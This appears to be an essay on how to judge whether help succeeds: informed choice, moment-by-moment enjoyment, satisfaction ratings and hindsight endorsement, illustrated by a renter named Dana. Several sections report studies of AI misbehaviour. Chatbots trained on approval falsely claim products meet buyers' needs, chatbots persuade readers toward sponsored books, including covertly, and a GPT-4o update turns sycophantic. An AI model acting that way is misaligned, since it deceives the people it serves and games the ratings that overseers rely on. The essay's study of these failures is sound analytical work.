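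The agency cannot tell from this how many of the 60 uninformed renters who took C got what they would have chosen if informed. The sheet may only have put people off C, in which case 45 of the 60 would still take it, and agreement among them is 75%. But it could also have changed minds in both directions, and if it would win over all 40 renters who took A, only five of the 60 would stay with C, and agreement is about 8%. The results are consistent with both extremes and everything in between. Asking the same people before and after they read the sheet would narrow the range, though some may change their answer because they think the agency expects it.

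Written information can also convey only so much. Sunstein distinguishes knowing what you like while you have it from knowing in advance what you will like. He suggests that car buyers may learn the value of a rear-view camera only by using one, and a study that gives people facts can miss that value entirely.

Jacob Goldin and Daniel Reck's method uses people whose choices don't depend on how the options are presented. Suppose the agency's form has one flat, A or C, ticked in advance at random. When C is ticked, 70% of renters take C. When A is ticked, 40% take C. Assume that nobody picks a flat because the other one is ticked. Then 40% take C either way, 30% take A either way, and the remaining 30% take whichever flat is ticked. Among the renters who choose consistently, 57% take C and 43% take A.

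To conclude that 57% of all renters prefer C, the agency must assume that the people who follow the tick have the same preferences as the people who ignore it. This may be false. Perhaps those who follow the tick are busier, and would care more about a short commute if they stopped to think. Without the assumption, the agency knows only that between 40% and 70% of renters would take C if the tick had no influence. The method also assumes that consistent choosers choose well. If the agent told nobody about the bar, people can take C on every version of the form and still be wrong about C.

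The third approach comes from medicine. The psychologist Theresa Marteau's measure of informed choice combines what patients know about an option, their attitude towards it, and whether they take it. Suppose a clinic offers 100 people a screening test, and 60 of them know enough about it. Of those 60, 35 favour the test and take it, 10 are against it and decline, and 15 act against their attitude. The clinic scores 45%, because 45 of the 100 people know enough and act in line with their attitude. Talking the 10 refusers into the test would raise uptake but lower the score to 35%, provided that their attitudes stay the same.

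The measure needs only the person's attitude towards one option, so it doesn't require a utility function or even a complete ranking. For the same reason, it can't be used to choose between Dana's flats. If she knows the facts and likes all three, renting any of them counts as an informed choice. The measure also covers only the decision, not what follows, so a helper who explained everything well and then lost the lease would still get a perfect score.

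### Steering people with true facts

All three methods depend on somebody deciding what people learn and what they need to know. An agent who wants Dana to take C over B can influence her without lying. B wins on rent and commute, and C wins on space. The agent can split space into three facts: C has the larger bedroom, the larger kitchen and more storage. If Dana goes on counting advantages, C now wins by three to two, even though the flats are the same and she knows more about them than before.

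The agent can also choose the order in which Dana reconsiders her choices. Suppose the agent tells her about her cycle and asks her to reconsider her choice of B over C first. If she drops that choice to be consistent, C ranks first. If the agent had started with her choice of C over A, A could have ranked first instead. In either case, the agent can truthfully report that Dana reached a consistent view after careful reflection.

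In *What are you optimizing for?*, Stray, Vendrov and colleagues (2021) discuss recommender systems, the software that picks which posts or videos a person sees. They suggest showing users a summary of the past month's recommendations and use, giving them time to reflect, and asking how well it matches their goals. That should be more informative than counting clicks. But if the company writes the summary, it can mislead users by listing the documentaries they watched and leaving out the hours they spent on everything else.

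Controlling who counts as informed is harder to spot, because it doesn't require misleading anybody. Suppose an agency has moved 100 tenants into C. Forty care most about space, and all of them would choose C if fully informed. The other 60 care most about the commute, and only 12 of them would, so the true agreement is 52%. The agency counts only the tenants who pass a quiz on floor area. Thirty of the space group pass, along with 10 of the commute group, two of whom would choose C. Agreement among those who pass is 32 out of 40, or 80%. Suppose the quiz had instead been about train times, and 10 of the space group and 50 of the commute group had passed. If 10 of those 50 would choose C, agreement would have been 20 out of 60, or 33%.

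Asking about both subjects might not fix this, because the people who know most about flats may want different things from everyone else. A better check is for someone independent of the agency to pick tenants at random from all 100, explain the facts to them in more than one way, and see whether their choices stay the same.

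## Enjoyment measured moment by moment

Another way to judge help is to record how Dana's life feels afterwards, without considering Dana's choices. By this criterion, help succeeds if it gives the person more enjoyment than they would otherwise have had. Enjoyment here means how good an experience feels while it lasts.

Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997), in *Back to Bentham?*, distinguish two things that economists have called utility. Decision utility is the weight an outcome has in a person's choices, and experienced utility is the pleasure or pain it brings. They imagine a man with severe amnesia who owns two toasters. One works properly, and the other gives him a shock whenever he takes out the toast. By the next morning he has forgotten the shock and is indifferent between the toasters, so they have the same decision utility for him even though using the faulty one has lower experienced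 utility.

Totals of enjoyment are attractive in Dana's case because they can't form a cycle. If a year in A feels better overall than a year in B, and a year in B feels better than a year in C, then a year in A feels better than a year in C, whichever flat she picks from each pair. The total measures her feelings on a numerical scale and doesn't have to represent her preferences. Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin don't claim that feelings are all that matters, and they offer the total for cases where somebody has already judged, on other grounds, that enjoyment is a relevant standard.

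### Adding up how an episode feels

The basic unit is how a single moment feels, above or below a neutral point. Plotted over time, these feelings form a curve, and total enjoyment is the area between the curve and the neutral line, with area below the line counted as negative. Suppose Dana spends two hours cooking in C's large kitchen at +3, then three hours lying awake above the bar at −2. Her total for the evening is 6 − 6 = 0.

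The adding depends on three assumptions. A neutral stretch of time makes no difference to the total. Making any moment feel better never lowers the total. And replacing one part of an episode with a part that has a higher total improves the whole, whatever came before or after. *Back to Bentham?* proves that, given some technical conditions, these assumptions hold exactly when we can rank episodes by

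total enjoyment = ∫ v(u(t)) dt

where u(t) is the feeling recorded at time t, and v is a function that never falls as u rises and equals zero at the neutral point. The function v is there because a rating of 4 may not be twice as good as a rating of 2. A stronger assumption can take the place of the third one and make v unnecessary: if two episodes both improve by the same amount for the same length of time, their ranking stays the same. The total is then the plain sum used for Dana's evening.

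The third assumption can hold even though the best way to spend an afternoon depends on what the person did in the morning. A hard walk may be better than a book after computer work but worse after tennis. The curve records feelings, not activities, so a tiring morning has already lowered the rating of the walk. The consequence that order makes no difference is harder to accept. A holiday that starts badly and ends well gets the same total as its reverse if the person spends the same time at each level of feeling.

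The ratings must also keep their meaning over time, so that Dana's +3 in March means the same as her +3 in November. The neutral point matters most when episodes differ in length, because moving it changes the longer episode's total by more. If the ratings are evenly spaced, moving it changes the totals for a year in A and a year in C equally.

### Recording feelings as they happen

Researchers can prompt people during the day to record what they are doing and rate how they feel. If the prompts come at random times, the average rating multiplied by the person's waking hours estimates the day's total enjoyment. Kahneman and Sugden (2005) also consider the day reconstruction method, in which people divide the previous day into episodes and rate how each one felt. This avoids interrupting them but relies on their memory.

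Neither technique shows how Dana would have felt in a flat she didn't get, and if she is asked to predict it, she may be wrong. Kahneman and Sugden point out that people underestimate how far they will adapt to new circumstances and exaggerate the importance of whatever they are thinking about. *Back to Bentham?* cites experiments in which people couldn't predict how their liking for ice cream, low-fat yogurt or music would change over a week of repeated exposure. A trial weekend would give real ratings, though it may be too short for her to get used to the noise from the bar.

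### How a worse episode can leave a better memory

Asking people once, after an experience is over, is easier than asking them throughout, but it can reverse the verdict on which experience was better. Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues found this in *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less* (1993). In their experiment, 32 male students put one hand in water at 14 °C for 60 seconds. In a separate trial, they did the same with the other hand, then kept it in the water for another 30 seconds while the water warmed to about 15 °C, which most found less painful but still unpleasant. Half did the short trial first.

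The students then chose which trial to repeat, and 22 of the 32 chose the long one. During the trials they had turned a dial to show their discomfort on a scale from 0 to 14. Of the 21 whose discomfort fell by at least two points in the extra half-minute, 17 chose the long trial, compared with five of the other 11. In a repeat of the experiment without the dial, 24 of 37 participants chose the long trial.

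The explanation is that people seem to judge an episode mainly by its worst moment and its last, and to give its length little weight. An earlier study by Carol Varey and Kahneman shows the arithmetic. Participants judged episodes from discomfort ratings that another person had supposedly given every five minutes, on a scale from 0 to 10. Treating each rating as lasting five minutes gives these totals:

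| Ratings | Total discomfort (rating × minutes) | Average of worst and last |
|---|---:|---:|
| 2, 5, 8 | 75 | 8 |
| 2, 5, 8, 4 | 95 | 6 |

The second episode contains everything in the first plus five more minutes of discomfort, yet participants judged it much less unpleasant. Across all the episodes, the worst and last ratings accounted for 94% of the variation in participants' judgements, and duration explained only another 3%.

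Donald Redelmeier and Kahneman found the same pattern in patients at a Toronto hospital who rated their discomfort every minute during a colonoscopy. The average of the worst and last ratings correlated 0.67 with the patients' later rating of the whole procedure. Duration correlated only 0.03 with that later rating, although the procedures lasted from four minutes to over an hour. In a trial with 682 patients, doctors left the instrument in place for about a minute longer for a random half of them. The extra minute was mildly uncomfortable, but for many patients it was less painful than what came just before. The patients assigned the extra minute remembered the procedure as less bad than the other half did.

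Adding up momentary feelings counts the extra minute of discomfort as harm. Broome (1996), in *More pain or less?*, asks whether doctors should add it anyway, and Perrett (1999), in *Preferring more pain to less*, argues that the findings raise no serious ethical dilemma. The answer depends partly on how long a period the judge counts. The researchers hoped that a better memory would make patients more willing to have another colonoscopy if they needed one, and an early diagnosis could spare a patient far more than a minute of discomfort. *Back to Bentham?* allows an episode to have separate parts, such as a safari and later evenings spent showing slides of it. A judge can therefore include the memory and its effects, but the theory gives no rule for how many years to include.

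These experiments covered short episodes in which people were passive and felt either good or bad throughout, so we may not learn much from them about a year in a flat. But they are a reason not to replace momentary ratings with one overall rating at the end, such as a user's score for an AI assistant. Participants also don't seem to think, on reflection, that duration is unimportant. When Varey and Kahneman described a long and a short trial side by side, almost everyone chose the one with less pain.

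### Choosing the option that promises less happiness

A person can also knowingly give up enjoyment for something else. For *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier?* (2012), Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues asked 2,699 people about hypothetical decisions, such as whether to take a job paying $80,000 with about 7.5 hours of sleep a night or one paying $140,000 with about six. Most respondents said which option they would choose and which they thought would make them happier or more satisfied, while the others answered only one of these questions.

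Among people who answered both, the two answers agreed 83% of the time on average. Random mistakes can't explain all the disagreement, because most of it ran in one direction. Among patients in a Denver doctor's waiting room, 12% expected the job with more sleep to make them happier but would take the better-paid one, and only 1% said the reverse. For a choice close to Dana's, between low rent and a short commute, 11% expected to be happier with the short commute but would take the low rent, and 5% said the reverse. When students chose between following their interests and a more practical career, 35% of those who expected a difference thought their interests would make them happier but would choose the career, and 3% said the reverse. When the choice was between an apple and an orange, only 5% gave conflicting answers, in no particular direction.

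Benjamin and colleagues also asked students how the options would affect other parts of their lives. Expected happiness was still the best single predictor of what they would choose, but sense of purpose, control over their lives, their family's happiness and social status helped explain the rest. UCLA Anderson Review's *The Unhappy Quest for a Happiness Index* discusses whether such choices are mistakes. They don't look like mistakes about happiness, since the respondents chose options they expected to make them less happy.

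The choices were hypothetical, and the questions were about general happiness or satisfaction with life, not enjoyment summed over moments. The gap could be wider for enjoyment, because expected life satisfaction predicted choices better than expected happiness did. Even a modest gap is a problem if enjoyment is the only criterion. Suppose Dana would enjoy B more but takes A to save money for her sister's training. By that criterion, a helper who finds her A has failed, and one who talks her out of it has succeeded. I don't think a criterion for helping Dana can ignore her sister, so enjoyment can be evidence of success but not the whole of it.

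### What time spent shows about enjoyment

Online services have far more data on what people do than on how they feel, so they often infer enjoyment from behaviour. According to Stray and colleagues, early recommender systems often favoured items people were likely to click on, which rewarded catchy headlines. Companies including Yahoo and Facebook then began using dwell time, the time a person spends on a page before returning to the list. A catchy headline alone is less likely to produce a long dwell time, but Stray and colleagues warn that moving from clicks to total time in an app could increase addiction.

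Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare this to a party host who refills a bowl of potato chips after a guest empties it. The guest may love the chips, or may be hoping somebody will take them away. The paper's model shows how a company that only wants to please its users can make the same mistake as a host who refills the bowl when the guest wanted it gone.

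In the model, a user has two sets of preferences. If the current item appeals to an impulsive "system 1", the user automatically goes on to the next. Otherwise a reflective "system 2" decides whether to stay. System 2 gets an average value of v̄ from each item while it is still interested, and forgoes W, the value of doing something else. After each item it remains interested with probability q. Each item appeals to system 1 with probability p, which Kleinberg and colleagues call moreishness.

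A session therefore has two parts. System 2 stays interested for 1/(1 − q) items on average and gains v̄ − W from each. After that it wants to leave, but can't until an item fails to hook system 1. This takes another p/(1 − p) items on average, and each one costs W. Adding the two parts gives:

average session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

average net value = (v̄ − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

System 2 can foresee all this, and it doesn't open the app if the net value would be negative. With the invented values v̄ = 3, W = 1 and q = 0.5, raising only the moreishness has these effects:

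| Moreishness p | Average items viewed | Net value to system 2 |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.75 | 5 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 6 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0 (stays away) | 0 |

A company that sees only session length would think it was doing better and better, until the user suddenly quit. Sessions are longest at the point where the user gains nothing from them. Better content can lengthen sessions too. If p is 0 and q rises to 0.8, the average session is again five items long, but its net value is 10 instead of 1. The company can't tell from session length alone which kind of content it is offering.

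Engagement can be misleading even when nothing is moreish. For example, a long series of instructional videos can keep people watching when a short one would have taught them the same thing. Engagement is a reasonable guide when no content is very moreish and all of it is about equally valuable. Content that appeals to system 1 can also be better for system 2, so removing everything moreish wouldn't solve the problem. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest surveying a small number of users to check whether changes that lengthen sessions also make people happier with their sessions.

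In the model, system 2's preferences are the user's real ones, and each item has a definite value to system 2. Somebody whose reflective preferences form a cycle, like Dana's, has no such values. The model also doesn't measure enjoyment directly. The user may enjoy each extra item that hooks system 1, and prompts would then record pleasure during minutes that the model counts as a loss. Or the user may keep scrolling without enjoying it. Kleinberg and colleagues cite experiments in which people who stopped using social media did not appear less happy, and some appeared happier, so long sessions are weak evidence of enjoyment.

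### Raising enjoyment without improving the help

A helper can score well by concentrating pleasure in the hours that are recorded. For example, an app might give Dana an hour at +4 late in the evening and leave her tired the next day, at −1 for six hours. Her total is −2, but if the prompts stop at midnight, only the +4 is recorded. The theory gives later hours the same weight as earlier ones, so recording should continue after the help ends.

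Habits are harder to deal with, because they change what the person's life would be like without the help. Before Dana used the app, her evenings averaged +2. At first the app adds 1, raising them to +3. A year later she has got used to it, and her evenings average +2 with the app and −1 without it. Anyone who compares evenings with and without the app will now conclude that it adds 3, although she enjoys her evenings no more than she did before she had it. The right comparison is with how her evenings would have been if she had never formed the habit, which requires ratings from before she started or from similar people who never used the app.

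A helper can also lower what the person hopes for. *Measuring happiness under interpersonal comparison* describes a model in which people adapt to their past consumption, and the aspirations this creates make the present feel less good. If that is right, an agent could make Dana happier in a small flat by persuading her that she will never afford a larger one. Her pleasure would be real, so even perfect records of her feelings wouldn't reveal the problem. One sign would be that she enjoys the flat more but would still move to a larger one as soon as she learned she could afford it.

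People also lower their aims without anyone's encouragement. *Ecological Engineering* argues that people are bad at choosing what will make them happy, partly because they don't realise how much they adapt. Adaptation also makes the criterion less sensitive, since a helper gets little credit for an improvement Dana soon takes for granted and little blame for a loss she learns to live with.

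## Satisfaction ratings given after the help

Prompting Dana at random moments for a year would take a lot of work, so most helpers ask her once, after the help, how satisfied she is. Her answer is her reported satisfaction, and by this criterion the help succeeds if she rates it well. The rating doesn't require her to have a utility function, and it lets her count things that momentary feelings leave out, such as the money a cheap flat frees for her sister's training.

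### What goes into a rating

Dana's rating of her agent depends partly on the flat, but also on what she expected, how the agent treated her and what mood she is in when asked. Flat B is 15 minutes from work. An agent who told her to expect 25 minutes will probably get a better rating for it than one who promised ten. An agent who returns calls promptly may also score well despite finding her a poor flat. Dana may be right to rate that agent well, since considerate treatment is part of good help, but a single number doesn't separate the treatment from the flat.

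Her preference cycle makes her satisfaction scores harder to interpret, because they can depend on which other flat she has in mind. She may score A highly if she is thinking of B, which she usually rejects for A, and lower if she is thinking of C. The scores themselves, like totals of enjoyment, can't form a cycle.

Many chatbots collect ratings through thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons below each answer. Surveys often use a scale from 1 to 5 and may average the scores from several questions. Some companies show people two answers and ask which is better. Only some users respond, and they may differ from the rest.

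The wording of a rating scale can also require people to judge things they don't yet know. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) uses a 1-to-5 scale on which the top score is for a conversation that was smooth, thorough and accurate. A shopper can judge smoothness and thoroughness immediately, but may not find out whether the information was accurate until the purchase arrives.

### Training a chatbot to please the rater

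Liang and colleagues studied the effects of training a chatbot on ratings like these. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard way to train AI assistants, raters compare a chatbot's answers, and training makes answers like the preferred ones more likely.

The researchers built three settings, in which a chatbot helps people shop, choose a restaurant or pick an online course. Each conversation concerned three options, each with a price and eight features, such as a television's resolution, a restaurant's dietary options or a course's certificate. The chatbot could see all the features, but the customer had to ask about them. Each customer had one absolute requirement, and many also wanted the lowest price.

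This allowed the researchers to calculate what they call true utility. Buying nothing scores 0, and buying something that lacks the required feature scores −1. Any other purchase scores

true utility = lowest price of any option that meets the requirement ÷ price paid

In one scenario, the shopper needed a television with 8K resolution. Television A had it for $1,860 and television C for $1,438, so buying C would score 1 and buying A would score 0.77. Television B cost $1,010, but its listing didn't specify the resolution. A chatbot trained on immediate ratings told the shopper that B had 8K, and the shopper bought it.

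In the training, a larger language model, Llama-3.1-70B, took the place of human customers. It chose between the chatbots of two competing stores, producing 11,000 comparisons for each setting. As a check, the researchers gave ten of the scenarios to people, 30 for each, and every time the majority preferred the store the model had chosen.

Satisfaction rose and true utility fell during training in all three settings when the simulated customers compared the stores straight after the conversation. One shopping chatbot, built on the small model Llama-2-7B, ended with an average rating of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but an average true utility of −0.71. Buying nothing scores 0, so its customers would have done better, on average, to buy nothing. A different training algorithm gave much the same result, with a rating of 0.95 and a utility of −0.51.

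A shopper who has just finished the conversation can only predict how the purchase will turn out, and the prediction depends on what the chatbot said. Suppose none of the televisions has 8K. If the chatbot says so, the shopper leaves with 0. If it claims that the cheapest one has 8K and the shopper is 90% sure that this is true, the shopper buys it expecting 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8 and gets −1. A rater who compares the two conversations as soon as they end prefers the second, so training makes false claims more likely, which is gaming even though nobody at the company intended it.

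### Showing the outcome before asking for a rating

Liang and colleagues then changed only what the rater knew. After the customer decided, a language model simulated what happened next, for example that the new television turned out not to have 8K. The rater compared the stores after seeing this outcome. Because the simulation didn't draw on the chatbot's claims, a false claim no longer improved the outcome that the rater saw. The shopping chatbot now ended with a true utility of 0.18 instead of −0.71, but customers were less satisfied with it, and its rating was 0.41 instead of 0.97.

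The simulation doesn't have to be very accurate. When the researchers used the chatbot's own small model to simulate outcomes, true utility was still positive, at 0.12.

They also tested two finished shopping chatbots on 200 people. Each participant received a requirement, questioned one of the chatbots, decided whether to buy, and gave a rating from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the item met the requirement, and everyone gave a second rating. Finally, buyers could keep or return the item, and the researchers counted a return as regret.

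| Chatbot trained on | Rating before outcome | Rating after outcome | True utility | Regret rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Immediate ratings | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| Ratings after simulated outcomes | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

Nobody could have told from the first rating alone which chatbot was better. That rating correlated significantly with true utility for one chatbot, but not for the one trained on immediate ratings. So a rating can be informative about one helper and nearly useless for another, and it's likely to be least informative about a helper trained to get high ratings.

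### Why the same test would not work for Dana

The researchers could detect gaming only because each shopper had a fixed, known requirement. They could check every purchase against it and see that the ratings went up while the purchases got worse. In effect, they had given each shopper a utility function. Dana has three conflicting wishes and no formula for combining them, so if she gives her agent five out of five for flat C, there is no true utility to compare with her rating.

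The part of the method that checks facts does carry over. If the agent tells her that C's rent includes heating, anyone can check the lease, whatever she wants from a flat. But checking facts wouldn't catch an agent who steers her with true ones. Neither would the researchers' scoring method without a requirement to check against.

### Steering people with preferences of their own

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, tested this kind of influence on people with no assigned requirements. They asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to pick a book from a catalogue of 5,495 and told them they would receive it afterwards. The software randomly designated a fifth of the books shown to each reader as sponsored, usually without telling the reader.

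The researchers randomly assigned readers to one of five conditions. In the first, readers used an ordinary search page with the sponsored books at the top. In the second, they talked to a chatbot that listed a sponsored book first but described all the books neutrally. In the other three, the researchers told the chatbot to persuade readers to take a sponsored book. One of these three added nothing else, one added a warning and "Sponsored" labels for readers, and one added an instruction to hide what the chatbot was doing. The chatbots ran on five leading models of the time, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5.

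Afterwards, readers rated their satisfaction and their confidence that the book suited them, both from 1 to 5. They also chose between keeping the book and taking $1. They made this choice again after learning which books were sponsored and what the experiment was about.

| Condition | Chose a sponsored book | Satisfaction | Confidence in fit | Kept the book, before → after being told |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
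| Search page | 22.4% | 4.00 | 3.85 | 33.1% → 31.8% |
| Neutral chatbot | 26.8% | 4.19 | 3.84 | 30.3% → 27.0% |
| Persuading chatbot | 61.2% | 4.16 | 3.79 | 37.6% → 32.4% |
| Persuading, with labels | 55.5% | 4.11 | 3.78 | 38.8% → 33.8% |
| Persuading, concealed | 40.7% | 4.11 | 3.76 | 38.2% → 33.0% |

The neutral and persuading chatbots give the cleanest comparison because they used the same interface. Persuasion more than doubled the share of readers who took a sponsored book, yet satisfaction barely changed, and confidence in the fit didn't differ significantly between any conditions. Only 22% of readers who used the openly persuading chatbot reported noticing any bias. Someone monitoring this chatbot through its ratings would have had no reason to suspect that it was steering readers.

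It's less clear whether the steering did harm. In the chat conditions, the software found the five books closest to each request and picked one of them at random to be the sponsored book. On average, the sponsored book therefore suited the reader no better than the other four. If readers can tell which of five books suits them best, pushing them towards a random one should have given them worse matches. But if all five suited them about equally well, they lost little. Equal confidence is compatible with both, since nobody had read the book yet. Confidence could also plausibly have been slightly lower under concealed persuasion than with the search page, by as much as 0.23 points.

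Salvi and colleagues take the similar rates of keeping the book as a sign that the chatbots produced genuine conviction. They may be right, but a one-sided description can also convince a person. In the persuasion conditions, conversations were most likely to end in a sponsored choice when the chatbot added caveats about the other books or described them flatly. The researchers didn't control these tactics, so this is only a correlation, but an estate agent could use the same tactics when describing flats A and B.

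The second offer of $1 is hard to interpret too. In each persuasion condition, the share of readers who kept the book fell by about five percentage points once they knew about the persuasion, though they had learned nothing new about the book. They may have corrected an inflated opinion of it, or they may have given up a good book because they resented the manipulation.

### When a company trains on approval

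Sycophancy is the tendency of an AI model to agree with users or flatter them at the expense of accuracy. In April 2025 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released an update to its GPT-4o model that made it much more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

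The update added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data to the signals that OpenAI used in training. The company thinks this and other changes together weakened its main training signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Because several changes were involved and OpenAI called this an early assessment, we can't attribute the sycophancy to the ratings alone. OpenAI still considered the data useful, because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. A thumbs-up is weaker evidence, since users may give one because an answer is good or because it pleases them.

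Before the release, OpenAI gave the new model to a small number of users and compared it with the old one on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. The users seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI's release process didn't test for sycophancy, and the company went ahead because of the users' response. It finished the rollout on 25 April and began withdrawing the update three days later. The trial was unlikely to reveal the sycophancy because it measured the same kind of approval that OpenAI had trained the model to get.

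People may also approve of answers that take decisions away from them. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for "disempowerment potential", meaning that a conversation could leave users with false beliefs, lead them to make value judgements that weren't really their own, or lead them to act in ways that didn't fit their values. In one group of conversations, users repeatedly asked what to write to a romantic interest, and Claude supplied complete messages, including emojis, and said how many hours to wait before sending them.

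Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which Claude might seriously distort someone's view of reality, made up 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, but in fewer than 1% of those on software development. Claude models classified the conversations. More than 95% of their ratings were within one level of a human's, which is a loose standard on a four-level scale.

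Sharma and colleagues compared approval in a separate set of conversations in which users had given feedback. Conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential got a higher share of thumbs-up than average, for all three kinds of disempowerment potential. This doesn't prove that disempowering answers cause approval, since users who seek validation may rate generously anyway. The researchers also suggest that people may simply want to defer.

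The pattern changed when there were signs that users had acted on what Claude told them. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that approval then fell below average in the cases involving value judgements or actions. This resembles the drop in ratings among Liang's shoppers once they knew the outcome, but the evidence is weaker. The researchers found these cases through signs such as users writing that they regretted sending a message. Someone who writes that is also likely to press thumbs-down, so part of the drop comes from how the researchers picked the conversations. The cases also exclude users who regretted the advice but never returned to say so.

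The study offers a way to examine help for someone like Dana without scoring her result. If an assistant tells her that she is obviously a person who needs space, and then writes her email accepting flat C, a judge who doesn't know which flat is best for her can still see that the assistant has answered a question about her values for her. But the judge can't conclude that C was the wrong flat, because Dana might have chosen it herself.

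### Asking later

One remedy is to wait before asking for the rating. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published a few days before the longer account, attributes the sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback and says OpenAI will give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. After six months in flat C, Dana has lived with the heating bill and the bar, and the effect of her agent's charm has had time to fade.

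For a person with fixed preferences, Liang and colleagues prove how much a delay can help. Let r be what the person gets out of each period, and let γ, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight of each period relative to the one before. If a judge compares two helpers after seeing N further periods, the error in the estimated difference is at most

γᴺ⁺¹ (highest r − lowest r) / (1 − γ)

Suppose a period is a month, γ is 0.9 and r runs from −1 to 1. The largest possible difference between the helpers is then 20. In the worst case, the error is still 5.1 after 12 further months and 0.4 after 36, though most mistakes would be noticed sooner. But the proof assumes that the person wants the same things throughout, and Dana might not.

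Waiting also changes who answers. Suppose an agency houses 100 people, and after six months 60 are satisfied and 40 are not. Most of the dissatisfied tenants have moved out and ignore the survey, so the agency hears from 50 satisfied tenants and 10 dissatisfied ones. It reports 83% satisfaction, when the true figure is 60%. To prevent this, the agency would have to follow up with the tenants who left.

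Even a tenant who answers may have got used to the noise, or may judge the whole stay by its worst night and its last week. Her late rating, which she may have given in ten seconds on her phone, is also not the same as the considered approval some philosophers mean when they ask whether a person endorses help in hindsight.

### Asking once the outcome is known

Delaying the rating helps only if the person learns what they need to know in the meantime, so a judge can instead make sure that they learn it. This worked well in the shopping experiment, where the important outcome was a single fact. It worked less well when the rater learned only about the item the customer had bought. In one such case, a shopper wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks. One model had them for $950 and another for $770, but the chatbot said that only the $950 model did. The shopper bought that model and its racks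 were adjustable, so the outcome didn't reveal that the same feature was available for $180 less. Liang and colleagues present this as a failure of their own method, because a chatbot can still gain by withholding facts about options the customer didn't take.

The obvious fix is to tell the rater about every option. In the experiment, this aligned ratings with true utility. But it could lower Dana's rating even if the agent couldn't have done any better, because whichever flat she has, full information would remind her of another that she usually prefers to it.

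Somebody must also decide which outcomes to show, and an agency that summarises Dana's year in C for her can leave out the bar. The shopping experiment avoided this problem by keeping the chatbot's conversation out of the simulation. An agency could similarly have an outsider write the summary from bills, journey times and noise readings.

### Hiding who gave the help

In a blinded comparison, the rater judges the results without knowing who produced them or what the helper said about them. The shopping experiment wasn't blinded, because the raters read the conversations. A blinded version of the book experiment might give readers the plain catalogue descriptions of all five books a week later and ask which they would take. If the readers the chatbot had persuaded switched more often than the others, that would be evidence that its descriptions had distorted their choice. However, some readers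 might stick with a book just because they had already picked it.

Blinding removes the helper's charm, reputation and sales talk from the rating. It also removes whatever was good about the helper's manner, so a judge who thinks Dana deserves patience and honesty has to assess those separately. Dana can't be blinded to the flat she lives in, so she would have to compare written descriptions or short visits, which may miss the noise from the bar at two in the morning.

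Blinding can't resolve a preference cycle, either. If three agents each propose one of flats A, B and C, and Dana chooses between each pair at her usual rates without knowing who proposed which, each agent usually beats one rival and loses to the other. No agent is best, even though nobody has influenced her choices.

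## Endorsement in hindsight

Retrospective endorsement is a person's later judgement that the help was right, based on the preferences they hold by then. By this criterion, help succeeds if the person ends up endorsing it. Endorsing the help is different from rating it. A year after moving into flat C, Dana could give her agent four stars out of five without ever asking herself whether the agent had been right to find her that flat.

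People can be satisfied with a result and still not endorse the help. *Transforming Others* (Howard 2015) describes a parent who gambles a child's college fund on slot machines and quadruples it. The child may be happy with the money and still think the parent was wrong to risk it. People can also endorse help that led to a result they dislike. If the agent chose well given everything anyone knew at the time, and the city then spent a year digging up the street, Dana might hate living there but still think the agent did a good job.

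Endorsement is also more than the absence of regret. Dana may feel no regret about C simply because she never thinks about the other flats. She may also prefer B to C and still judge that the agent helped her in the right way. So endorsement is promising for someone with a preference cycle, who would usually swap any of the three flats for another. But much of the philosophical debate is about being glad, a simpler attitude that means preferring what happened to what would have happened otherwise. Dana's cycle affects that attitude as much as it affects her choices.

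### A limit on later dissatisfaction

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, turn endorsement into a rule for AI systems that may change what people want. They write τ for the whole course of events, including what the system did and how the person's beliefs and preferences changed along the way. θ_T stands for the person's preferences at the end, at time T. D measures how dissatisfied the person is with τ when judging by θ_T, and it is high if they would think some readily available revision of events better. The system may act only in ways that keep this dissatisfaction below a tolerance ε:

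D(τ; θ_T) < ε

The system's goal is to improve the person's well-being, as far as it can estimate this. Endorsement in hindsight limits how the system may pursue that goal, by ruling out ways the person would end up rejecting. The person judges the whole course of events, so a miserable first month can be acceptable if they later think it was worth it.

Kanwal and Tran propose the rule but report no experiment on it. They leave open how to find out what D is, which parts of the past count as revisable, and how to combine a person's conflicting wants at time T. In Dana's case, if the choice of flat counts as revisable, she would usually judge some swap an improvement, so none of the three flats would reliably pass. Any of them could pass if only the agent's conduct counts as revisable.

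The verdict also depends on which date T is. Kanwal and Tran use a single date for simplicity, and mention that one could instead require endorsement over a period.

### Asking whether the person would do it again

To measure endorsement, it is better to ask people whether the agent was right to act as it did than whether they would do it again. Their answer to the second question may be about the future instead of the past. Dana might not want to repeat a useful trial weekend in C, because she already knows what the flat is like.

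Questions about the flat itself have to name an alternative. Suppose that Dana's preferences haven't changed after a year, and that her answers follow the same invented rates as her original choices. The chance that she says she would take her flat again is then:

| Flat Dana has | Chance of a yes against one alternative | Chance of a yes against the other |
|---|---:|---:|
| A | 80% (against B) | 40% (against C) |
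| B | 70% (against C) | 20% (against A) |
| C | 60% (against A) | 30% (against B) |

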